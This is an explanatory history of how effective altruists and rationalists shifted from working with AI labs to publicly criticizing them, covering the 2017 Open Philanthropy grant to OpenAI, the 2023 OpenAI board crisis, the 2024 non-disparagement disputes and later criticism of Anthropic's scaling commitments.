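# How effective altruists and rationalists went from working with AI labs to criticizing them in public

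## Why the movement worked with the labs, 2015 to early 2023

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good they can. Many of them consider artificial intelligence (AI) one of the gravest risks the world faces. The rationalists, a community that grew up around the web forum LessWrong, overlap with EA and were early to argue that advanced AI could cause human extinction. People from these communities have funded, staffed, governed and in some cases founded the "labs", the companies that build the most capable AI systems, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

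Between 2017 and 2026, effective altruists and rationalists changed their norm for dealing with the labs, the shared expectation reflected in what people praise, avoid or are penalized for. The early norm favored working with the labs, on the view that advocates would do the most good through funding, jobs, advice and private persuasion. After OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, selective criticism gained support. This meant publicly criticizing labs that break trust while keeping ties to more careful ones. By 2026 a third camp wanted open confrontation with every lab racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), whatever the lab's intentions.

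### Labs that began in worry

DeepMind was the first of these labs, and one of its founders, Shane Legg, had written a doctoral thesis on superintelligence and was an early proponent of safety work. Safety work aims to make AI systems less dangerous, while capabilities work makes them more powerful. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a longtime funder of work on AI risk, missed DeepMind's first funding round but joined two later ones and ended up owning about 1 percent of the company.

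OpenAI followed in 2015 as a nonprofit. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported evidence from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Musk and Altman had agreed to build AI more safely than the profit-driven companies behind Google and Facebook. Musk testified that the idea grew out of an exchange in which Google's Larry Page called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above that of AI. His testimony is hardly neutral, since he was accusing OpenAI of betraying its mission, but Fortune (2026) also described weeks of talks between the two men about their fears before the launch.

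Anthropic began in 2021, when a group of OpenAI researchers left to start what they pitched as a more safety-minded lab, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei. Tallinn led the first funding round, of $124 million, and the investors also included Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds much EA giving (Anthropic 2021). Anthropic announced that the second round, of $580 million, was led by Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the crypto exchange FTX and then one of EA's most prominent donors. People worried about AI risk had now helped fund two new competitors, first OpenAI in response to Google and then Anthropic in response to OpenAI.

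### The 2017 grant

The most formal of these ties dates from March 2017, when Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the largest EA-aligned funder of AI safety work, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, spread evenly over three years. As part of the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee the lab's safety and governance work.

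OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this larger proposal. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that general support would probably do some good by itself, but that "the case for this grant hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It wanted to get close to companies that were explicitly trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fit best. It expected such companies to give people a place to do safety research, to make the subject respectable, and to shape policy once transformative AI looked near. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

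Open Philanthropy expected the size of the grant to surprise people. It reasoned that if transformative AI came sooner than expected, within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on events than any organization that worked only on reducing risk. It also thought that nobody could plan well ten years ahead, so it preferred a working relationship that let it react to events to betting on any one line of research. When OpenAI launched, it had stressed distributing AI broadly, while Open Philanthropy thought that institutions might need to keep some breakthroughs secret. By 2017, Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement that remained between them.

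Open Philanthropy also wrote down how it would judge the partnership. Each year it would ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities or Open Philanthropy's thinking, whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading groups, and how closely the two sides agreed about risk. Renewal after three years would depend on whether OpenAI appeared to be "a significant positive force" for reducing risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one. The funder was prepared to keep paying a lab that did not yet reduce risk, provided it could move the lab in that direction. People still disagree about whether the board seat ever had that effect.

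Open Philanthropy also disclosed personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who were researchers there, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. They lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind largely on its technical advisers' views. It did not specify which advisers, so outsiders could not tell how much of that judgment came from OpenAI's staff. Karnofsky stayed on OpenAI's board until 2021 and left because of Daniela Amodei's role in founding Anthropic.

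In October 2017, seven months after the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group closest to the rationalists. OpenAI's grant, also over three years, was eight times as large. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy explained that it was still skeptical of MIRI's research, although a very positive review from a respected machine learning researcher had raised its opinion. It also said it had limited a 2016 grant to $500,000 because a larger one might have signaled a stronger endorsement than it intended.

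Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI came with a board seat, which some people called cheap because the grant was only 3 percent of OpenAI's eventual $1 billion endowment. The rationalist blogger Ben Hoffman disagreed in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). He argued that if $30 million meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI was getting something other than money, most obviously the visible backing of a major safety funder. One commenter pointed out that donors had only pledged the $1 billion, so $30 million in hand might matter a good deal. Hoffman answered that, in that case, Open Philanthropy was scaling up an organization that increased the danger. Another commenter could think of nobody who had concluded from the grant that OpenAI must be serious about safety. Hoffman was worried that a newcomer a year later would see OpenAI and MIRI in the same portfolio,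 hear no criticism of either, and take that for a consensus.

Open Philanthropy's caution about MIRI supports part of Hoffman's account, since Open Philanthropy had itself treated the size of a grant as a signal. But the harm he described depends on OpenAI being bad for safety, and he and Open Philanthropy disagreed about that.

### Careers inside the labs

The movement sent the labs people as well as money. In July 2017, 80,000 Hours, an EA nonprofit that gives career advice, ran a podcast interview with Dario Amodei and advertised it as a guide to training for a job at OpenAI or DeepMind. OpenAI then had about 55 staff, and its safety team was Amodei and Christiano, with a third person about to start. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, Wiblin (2017) told listeners that the team was hiring and that they should get in touch. Amodei compared safety work to installing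 a fire alarm. He did not see it as a way to slow AI down, and guessed that his own research might speed AI up slightly. Wiblin also reported that OpenAI and DeepMind were cooperating closely to prevent a race to deploy unsafe systems, so listeners had little reason to think that joining one lab meant racing against the other.

In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, Wiblin and Harris (2018) also passed on Leike's instructions for getting hired at DeepMind. Later that year, in *Fast paths into aligning AI as a machine learning engineer* (2018), they described how Daniel Ziegler had dropped out of a doctorate at Stanford, prepared for six weeks and got a job at OpenAI. Ziegler thought many others might do the same.

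80,000 Hours counted moves like these as its main product. In its review of 2018, it described a law student who had planned to practice corporate law until an adviser suggested AI policy, and who now intended to join OpenAI. It also described a former lawyer who had gone on to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, and credited its job board with placements at DeepMind. When 80,000 Hours asked donors and researchers how much it was worth to get someone into one of its most valued roles one to three years sooner, they typically said more than $1 million in donations. At $1 million each, thirty such moves would have been worth as much as the whole OpenAI grant. The group warned that this way of estimating value had many problems, and not all of the roles were at labs.

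### Whether to argue in public

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI and the best-known rationalist writer on AI risk, wrote on Twitter that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He blamed the launch for destroying an emerging spirit of cooperation in the field. A LessWrong user opened a thread on how to think about and deal with OpenAI, but was not sure that a public discussion was a good idea.

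Much of the thread was about that doubt. One participant opposed any public debate, arguing that outsiders did not understand OpenAI's plans or incentives, so their proposals would be useless to it. Many OpenAI staff had come out of the community and would find it painful to learn that friends were plotting against them, the participant argued. They might cut off contact, and those who stayed at the company would listen less, so one-on-one meetings would work better. Another participant had once trusted in something like a "benevolent conspiracy" that knew which conversations would help, but no longer believed in it. This participant argued that the reasoning had to happen in public because no private forum spanned the organizations and kept a record of the arguments. Someone who had worked at OpenAI for more than five years agreed that the community should have these conversations in the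 open, but admitted that they had caused a lot of anxiety.

An EA Forum post from the same year asked why readers were not more alarmed that many of OpenAI's leading safety researchers had just left. One possible response it listed was to stop endorsing OpenAI's non-safety jobs, which were prominent on the 80,000 Hours job board, though the author said this was a question and not a recommendation. A researcher who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in 2019 replied that people with inside experience and a negative impression felt constrained and conflicted about speaking publicly. That weakens the advice to leave things to the well informed, since some of the best-informed critics could not easily speak.

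### Alexander's case for keeping the alliance

Scott Alexander, who writes one of the most widely read rationalist blogs, published a full defense of working with the labs in 2022. He admitted that the arrangement looked strange, as if Exxon and Greenpeace both belonged to a "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. Readers kept asking him why people who thought AI might end the world did not treat AI companies the way environmentalists treat oil companies.

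His answer starts from race dynamics, the competition that pushes each lab to move faster and spend less on safety than it would alone. A single careful team with a clear lead could study safety at its own pace. If the safety community campaigned to shame AI companies, it would most hurt the ones capable of shame, which in 2022 meant DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their leaders might have second thoughts, or their employees might grumble and quit, and these companies would slow down. Companies just behind them that cared less about safety, such as Facebook and Salesforce, would carry on and take the lead.

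A campaign against the labs would also lose the movement the benefits of working with them. The labs funded safety teams and gave them access to the latest models. Most of the AI researchers the movement hoped to recruit were students, academics or open-source developers who were neutral or mildly friendly, and a campaign against AI research could make them see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. The companies were also listening to a proposal for a common policy on publishing dangerous results. Alexander called the argument for opposing them "pretty slim, actually". He did not object to slowing AI in itself and was willing to consider regulation, even rules that favored the biggest companies, but American rules would not bind China.

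He summarized all this by asking whether readers would prefer that OpenAI get superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044, or China in 2048. He said he had made up the dates.

Slowing OpenAI would allow four more years of safety research, but Facebook would then build the AI and make less use of that research. Leaving OpenAI alone is the better choice only if its extra care reduces the risk by more than those four years would. Alexander put no numbers on either quantity, so suppose, purely for illustration, that a careful builder is 10 percentage points less likely to cause a catastrophe than a careless one, and that each year of research reduces the risk by 2 points. Four years then reduce it by 8 points, and OpenAI in 2040 is safer. If each year reduces the risk by 3 points, four years reduce it by 12, and Facebook in 2044 is safer. Waiting for China would allow eight years of research,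 which reduce the risk by 16 points even at the lower rate, so preferring OpenAI to China requires a much larger gap in care, or a strong view about whose values should prevail. Alexander saw that much depended on the length of the delay, and wrote that if the real dates were 2030 and 2060, the extra thirty years might revolutionize alignment.

The conclusion needs more than a short delay, though:

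- OpenAI has to remain the careful lab until 2040.
- Its care has to make a difference, which it will not if nobody knows by then how to align a superintelligence.
- Facebook's date has to stay put when OpenAI slows down. In the LessWrong thread a year earlier, one participant had argued that OpenAI's publications were what drew new companies into the field, and in that case a slower leader would mean slower followers.
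- Criticism has to make a lab slower. If it made the lab more careful at the same speed, no lead would change hands.

### Grace's reply

In December 2022, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts answered Alexander, along with many other objections to slowing AI, in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She first argued that restraint is common, since concern about safety or ethics has held back many valuable technologies, including nuclear energy and human cloning. She then asked whether AI developers were in an arms race at all. In her simplest model, two players each decide whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other, so each player does better by building, whatever the other does. Next she supposed that if anyone builds, everyone may lose ten units in a catastrophe. Each player's payoffs then depend on how likely the catastrophe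 is.

| | No risk of catastrophe | 50% risk | Certain catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither player builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| You alone build | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Only the other player builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| Your best policy | Always build | Do what the other does | Never build |

If *p* is the probability of catastrophe, building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, which is worse than nothing once *p* exceeds 45 percent. Building against a rival who also builds is worth −1 − 10*p*, which is better than holding back (−10) until *p* reaches 90 percent. Between those values, each player does best by matching the other, so mutual restraint is stable if each expects it. Grace stressed that the payoffs were invented, and human extinction would be much worse than losing ten times a research budget. In a more elaborate model, she gave unaligned AI only a 7 percent chance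 of causing doom and assumed a rival who put everything into speed. The best response was still to put everything into safety, because half of that work also protected the rival's system. She concluded that it was not obvious that the labs were in an arms race, or that going faster would help.

Grace also objected to calling pressure on the labs "defection" against friends. She argued that many AI researchers shared the worry about extinction, and that none of them had a right to endanger the world. If people were really worried that the labs would retaliate, they should describe the concern as "we might get punished". She doubted that having a sympathetic person inside a lab would help much if the lab turned the dangerous machine on anyway, although she would "still pay a lot to be in the room to try".

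Grace's models do not refute Alexander's narrower claim that shame works mainly on the labs able to feel it. She also proposed slowing AI down by convincing the ten most relevant lab leaders, though she said she had little evidence that this would work. That approach requires people whom those leaders will meet. The two writers agreed on the state of opinion. Alexander observed that most people in the movement were not fighting the companies. Grace wrote that people worried about extinction had historically dismissed slowing AI down, and that there seemed to be a "quasi-taboo" on the topic, at least in her corner of a large community.

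### Criticizing individuals

In early 2023 a guest at a party in the San Francisco Bay Area heard someone tease a friend for "selling out" by working at a large lab. The guest responded on the EA Forum with *Please don’t criticize EAs who “sell out” to OpenAI and Anthropic*, arguing that people could criticize organizations but should not criticize one another's career choices unless asked. The guest's reasons were that outsiders rarely know why someone took a job, that unsolicited advice is annoying, and that the community should be kind to everyone trying in good faith because it is so uncertain which safety strategy will work. Many readers took this as a defense of people who do capabilities work, and the guest corrected the text to say that it concerned only safety staff at the labs.

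Most of the replies were still critical. One commenter argued that a person's standing in EA should depend on their career choice, since most of their impact comes from their career, and called cutting-edge capabilities work the most harmful career there was. The same commenter thought the correction helped less than it seemed to, because a company can label a job "AI safety" and fill it with work that mainly makes money. Another pointed to FTX, whose fraud had come to light a few months before, and argued that under the proposed norm, people with suspicions would have kept quiet around the staff who could have answered them. This commenter added that you find out whether people are acting in good faith by telling them your objection and hearing what they say. A more sympathetic reader rejected most of the post's reasoning but agreed with its title, saying that EAs at the labs might well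 be doing a lot of good by getting colleagues to worry about safety.

By then, 80,000 Hours was less sure of its own advice. In June 2023 it published a review of jobs at the leading labs, later revised as *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (80,000 Hours and Koehler, 2024). In the 2023 version, it still considered a lab job the best option for some readers. But it thought that speeding up AI across the board was probably harmful, and it advised readers against certain roles, such as making large training runs more efficient, unless they felt very good about the lab. It declined to recommend a particular lab from among OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

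## The OpenAI board crisis and the turn to selective criticism, 2023 to 2024

The "quasi-taboo" that Grace described broke within months. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Jaan Tallinn had helped found, published an open letter calling on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Musk and thousands of others signed it. A week later, Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that he had not signed because six months was far too short. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and said governments should be willing to enforce it by bombing a rogue data center. That spring Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, started PauseAI, which organized street protests.

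These campaigners wanted every lab to stop, even those that had behaved well. But over the next year and a half, most of the movement's arguments were about whether anyone could trust OpenAI.

### The dispute over Toner's paper

By autumn 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had shrunk to six people. Three worked for the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and joined the board in 2021, the year Karnofsky left it. Willison, in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, cited New York Times reporting that the directors had been fighting for more than a year, partly over who should fill the empty seats. Removing a director took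 a majority, so if Brockman sided with Altman, removing Altman would take all four other votes.

In October Toner and her co-authors published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper on how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. They proposed using costly signals, which CSET, the Georgetown center where Toner worked, defined as statements or actions that will make the sender lose something if they back down. A company that publicly commits to testing its models, for example, risks its reputation if it skips the tests. One case study covered the release of chatbots. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, *Decoding Intentions* criticized the hype around ChatGPT and the "race to the bottom" on safety that it may have started, and praised Anthropic for initially holding back its own chatbot, Claude.

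The paper angered Altman. Futurism reported that he reprimanded Toner in an email seen by The New York Times, writing that the paper put OpenAI at risk during a Federal Trade Commission investigation. Toner told the board that she wished she had phrased parts of the paper better. She later said that Altman had started lying to other directors to get her off the board. The Decoder relayed a similar account from The New Yorker, based on an unnamed source.

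Sutskever, like Altman, objected to the paper. In sworn testimony from October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he called publishing it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He had discussed Toner's removal with Altman and at one point supported it. But he had wanted Altman gone for at least a year, and had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". When the independent directors asked him for evidence, he sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

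### Five days in November

On Friday, November 17, the four directors fired Altman and removed him from the board. OpenAI (2023) said that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the board to do its job. Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chairmanship and quit in protest.

In a meeting after the firing, the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the company's mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent with the mission, and thought she had said so even more directly. He disagreed with her, though he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right.

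That weekend the directors also spoke to Dario and Daniela Amodei about a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea, that the other directors were much more supportive, and that Toner seemed the keenest. The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. In a reply quoted by Marketing AI Institute, Toner said that she was not the one who made the call happen, and she disagreed with Sutskever's recollection that the other directors had supported a merger.

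On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. On Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team, and OpenAI's staff began signing a letter that threatened to follow them unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. By that evening 747 of the 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever signed too and said publicly that he regretted his part in the firing. He later testified that he had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way.

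On Tuesday, November 21, the board agreed to rehire Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. In their messages to staff, Altman and Taylor said that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board, and Altman said that OpenAI had not lost a single employee.

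### Was it an EA coup?

The directors who fired Altman have kept to the reason they gave that Friday. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reported Toner's first long account. Toner said that Altman had withheld information for years and sometimes lied outright, and that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, she testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). Altman rejected this on the stand. McCauley testified similarly, describing "repeated crisis events" and real doubts about whether the board could believe its chief executive (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

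A different story spread much faster, in which effective altruists had seized the company because they feared its technology. McCauley testified that, after the firing, the board heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". The Daily Beast blamed an ideology that all the plotters seemed to share to some degree. It quoted an OpenAI spokesman who said that none of the directors were effective altruists, and added that this had been quickly debunked. OpenAI's lawyer was still using the story in 2025, when asking Sutskever about connections that linked Toner to Anthropic through Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky, and Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei.

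The story explains the votes poorly, although the connections are real and the merger call so soon after the firing does not help the directors' case. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* named Toner and McCauley as the directors who had worked in the EA movement, and they held only two of the four votes needed. The memo came from Sutskever, who opposed a merger with Anthropic. Shear, who had no role in the firing, said that the cause was not a "specific disagreement on safety", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil* (2023). Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, reported that Toner denied the board had wanted to slow OpenAI's work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, concluded that Altman's conduct merited the firing and that neither EA nor AI safety explained it, though as a prominent rationalist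 blogger he belonged to one of the communities under suspicion.

The law firm WilmerHale investigated the firing for a committee of the new board, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. WilmerHale similarly attributed the firing to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had rushed, had not made a full inquiry, and had given Altman no chance to respond.

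Honesty and safety are hard to separate here, though. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. A director can object to being misled about a safety review without having a view on whether the product is dangerous.

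Some of the evidence was also weak. Sutskever's memo included a claim about Altman and the safety review of another model, GPT-4 Turbo. Under questioning, he admitted that he had heard about this only from Murati and had not thought to check with the other people involved. He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

### What the crisis cost

The movement had once highly valued a seat on OpenAI's board, and the 2017 grant had come with one. After November 2023, nobody with Toner's or McCauley's background remained on the board. In March 2024, Altman regained his seat, and OpenAI added three directors who had led the Gates Foundation, Sony Entertainment and Instacart. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified at the 2026 trial that she had worried the new members lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

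The directors had the legal power to fire Altman, but nearly all of the staff and the main investor opposed the decision, and it was reversed in less than a week. The directors can be blamed for moving fast and giving the employees almost no evidence, and a better-prepared board might have won. But the employees could have threatened any board with leaving for Microsoft, and Open Philanthropy had not considered that possibility when it explained why the partnership was worth $30 million.

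In the 2021 LessWrong thread, the main argument for private persuasion had been that people at OpenAI would stop listening to public critics. By 2024, the crisis had left much less of that goodwill to protect. One LessWrong commenter guessed that Altman had sought effective altruists' cooperation while OpenAI was small because it gave the company moral legitimacy. Hoffman had made much the same complaint about the grant in 2017.

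### The 2024 documents

Until the spring of 2024, critics of OpenAI had to rely mostly on rumor and on the directors' brief statement. In May, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbade them to criticize the company. Anyone who broke the agreement could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Jacob Hilton, a former researcher, said he had signed only to keep his equity and had not been allowed to reveal that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on safety and governance, had refused to sign and expected to lose shares he estimated at about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

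Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have been in its documents, and that he "did not know this was happening". The company soon released most former employees from the agreements. Twelve former employees later filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit. Fortune (2025) reported that in a declaration attached to the brief, Todor Markov, who by then worked at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, accused Altman of lying to staff about how much he knew. The jury decided the case for OpenAI on the ground that Musk had sued too late, so it did not settle whether Markov's accusation was true.

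Before the agreements became public, outsiders could take the fact that so few former employees had complained as a sign that things were going reasonably well inside the company. Once people learned that departing employees had, in effect, been paid not to complain, their silence was no longer much evidence of anything.

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI the same month. In 2018, 80,000 Hours had passed on his advice about getting hired at DeepMind. At OpenAI, he and Sutskever, who also left, had led the Superalignment team, which worked on how people could keep control of AI systems much smarter than themselves. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had not received the resources the company had promised it. OpenAI then disbanded the team. Late in the year it also dissolved the AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of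 artificial general intelligence. Campbell, who worked on that team, left too.

Leike went straight to Anthropic, so his resignation was a judgment on OpenAI, not on building advanced AI. Toner and McCauley drew a broader lesson in The Economist, writing that if any company could have governed itself well, it would have been OpenAI, and that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

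In June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked all AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that ban criticism about risks, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with directors, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies to support open criticism and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed. Kokotajlo, Hilton and Daniel Ziegler signed by name. Ziegler's six weeks of preparation for a job at OpenAI had been one of 80,000 Hours' success stories. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous.

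### The case for criticizing some labs

Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI safety researcher, had launched AI Lab Watch that April. He listed actions that labs should take to prevent extreme risks, scored several labs on what they had done, and published the criteria and scores on a website. A lab could see which actions would raise its score. Readers could also disagree with a particular criterion or its weight, which is harder to do with a general impression that one company is more careful than another.

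In a LessWrong discussion soon after the resignations, one participant argued that criticism of the labs was a public good that too few people had a reason to provide. Many people entering AI safety hoped to work at a lab one day and expected that a reputation as a critic would rule it out. Most of the field's money came from the labs or from Open Philanthropy, which the participant thought favored strategies the labs liked. Groups that criticized the labs more openly had been called "unilateralist" or "not serious".

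Stein-Perlman preferred to call his own work evaluation. He thought that criticism was not good by default and that it was often useful to notice what labs did well. He wrote that feedback from senior people in AI safety had been overwhelmingly positive. The other participant thought this was because AI Lab Watch did not really threaten the labs' interests, least of all those of Anthropic, which it rated highest and which senior safety researchers favored. In this participant's view, effective altruists also accepted detailed scores more readily than a challenge to the whole strategy of relying on labs' voluntary commitments. Still, the participant thought that criticizing the labs had become "genuinely less taboo" than a year earlier. Stein-Perlman noted that people often kept their criticism private because they worried about the effects on themselves, their organizations or their associates.

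Selective criticism answers Alexander's 2022 argument that shame slows down only the labs capable of feeling it. If critics reward labs for keeping promises and penalize them for breaking them, a lab can avoid the penalty by being careful, without slowing down more than that requires. Toner's paper also supports penalizing broken promises, since a public promise is a costly signal only if breaking it has consequences for the company. But this works only if outsiders can tell which labs are careful. The non-disparagement agreements had just shown how much a lab could hide, and a scorecard based on public information leaves out whatever labs keep hidden.

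Participants also disagreed about whether lab staff should stay. The one who wanted more criticism urged them to think seriously about leaving for government work, where they might achieve more. Another replied that the labs could end up with almost nobody who took safety seriously. The first conceded some of this, and suspected that after so many departures the case for staying was now stronger at OpenAI than at Anthropic or DeepMind.

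### What funders would tolerate

In a LessWrong comment after the crisis, Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit behind the site, described which criticisms of AI labs were safe for groups that depended on Open Philanthropy. He wrote that the funder was now "pretty OK with people criticizing OpenAI", because the firing had ruined its relationship with the company and left no social capital to protect. He thought criticizing Anthropic was still "slightly risky". Open Philanthropy would accept a mixture of praise and criticism, he thought, but would consider it bad judgment to tell Anthropic that it was harmful for the world or should stop. He added that Open Philanthropy had once been much worse about this and that its concern for its reputation did more damage in other areas.

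This is Habryka's account alone, and he labeled it as speculation. He also had a stake, because his list of organizations that could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money included his own. Stein-Perlman, in the other discussion, was "pretty sure" that Open Philanthropy liked good criticism of the labs. Both could be right if "good" criticism means the kind Stein-Perlman was publishing, which is roughly what Habryka said the funder would accept. Another commenter said the grants were missing because Open Philanthropy had very few staff working on technical safety grants and funded little in that area.

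### OpenAI jobs on the 80,000 Hours board

80,000 Hours had to decide what to do about OpenAI, which many of its readers no longer trusted. An EA Forum writer had already complained to it privately about its job listings at OpenAI and Anthropic, which included IT support and product engineering roles under a banner that called them "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems. The group took down one listing, and nine months later the writer published the complaint. A commenter who defended safety jobs at the labs argued that capabilities researchers might take the risks more seriously if they had lunch every day with someone who was worried, and that only employees could blow the whistle. The writer called this the crux and replied that the employees' presence might be worth it if they would really do so, but asked when they would do it if not now.

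In July 2024, after the resignations, Raymond Arnold of the LessWrong team asked 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board altogether. He argued that the company had been manipulative and reckless, and that EA organizations should not go out of their way to supply it with talent, even if it made sense for some individuals to work there. He thought OpenAI should have some way to return to good standing, but found it hard to imagine one after the non-disparagement agreements. He would have removed Anthropic too, though he considered that case less clear.

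Conor Barnes, who ran the 80,000 Hours job board, agreed that OpenAI had behaved manipulatively and said he had lost confidence that it would prioritize safety. He still kept some of its listings, which 80,000 Hours had already cut down to information security and direct safety work after the news in May. Barnes said that a listing was not an endorsement of the employer. He argued that preventing the theft of OpenAI's models would benefit the world even if the company turned out to be reckless.

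## The break with Anthropic and the case for open confrontation, 2025 to 2026

In 2024 even Raymond Arnold, who wanted 80,000 Hours to drop OpenAI's job listings, was less sure it should drop Anthropic's. Over the next two years a growing number of critics turned against Anthropic, the lab with the closest ties to the movement.

### The arguments of 2025

In a June 2025 LessWrong essay, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued that people who fear AI should have the courage to say so plainly and without embarrassment, because listeners will treat a view as fringe if the speaker presents it apologetically. That September he and Yudkowsky published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

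Two other LessWrong writers, Ishual and Mateusz Bagiński, addressed safety researchers at the labs. They argued that many of these researchers privately thought the race was unacceptably likely to end in human extinction or disempowerment, and would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence. They urged researchers who held this view to say so in public.

A writer on the EA Forum described Anthropic's leading researchers as "moderate accelerationists". The writer looked at eight people who had worked together at OpenAI, most of them on scaling up or releasing the early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and who went on to found, lead or advise Anthropic. The writer thought they had sped up AI without producing a safety breakthrough that made up for it. The writer also believed that nobody could control artificial general intelligence well enough to stay safe. Readers who doubt that will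 value Anthropic's safety research more than the writer did.

Late in the year Mikhail Samin, who runs the AI Governance and Safety Institute, argued that Anthropic was untrustworthy and would remain so unless its governance changed. He accused its leaders of breaking or quietly withdrawing promises and of lobbying against safety bills, and he doubted that its board could hold them accountable. He conceded that the other leading labs were worse. He wrote mainly for Anthropic's staff and asked them to decide in advance what evidence would make them leave.

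### Checking three of Samin's charges

Samin's first charge was that Dario Amodei had privately told people that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. Dustin Moskovitz and the FTX executive Nishad Singh, both early investors, came away believing this was a commitment. Anthropic's published statements did not go that far. In its 2023 essay on its core views, the company said it aimed to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities" and had held back the first version of Claude, but it did not promise to stay behind its rivals. When it released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, it said the model beat its peers on most of the common benchmarks. The documents therefore confirm that Anthropic moved to the frontier, but the evidence that it promised not to comes from people's memories of private conversations.

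The charge about pausing is better documented. Anthropic promised in 2023 to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training". This promise appeared in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will have in place before it builds more capable models. The October 2024 version left the promise out, and Samin found no mention of the change in the company's list of revisions. Anthropic still promised in 2024 to pause training if a model outgrew its security measures, but it no longer promised to prepare for a pause. In February 2026, a few months after Samin's post, it also gave up its unilateral commitments to pause.

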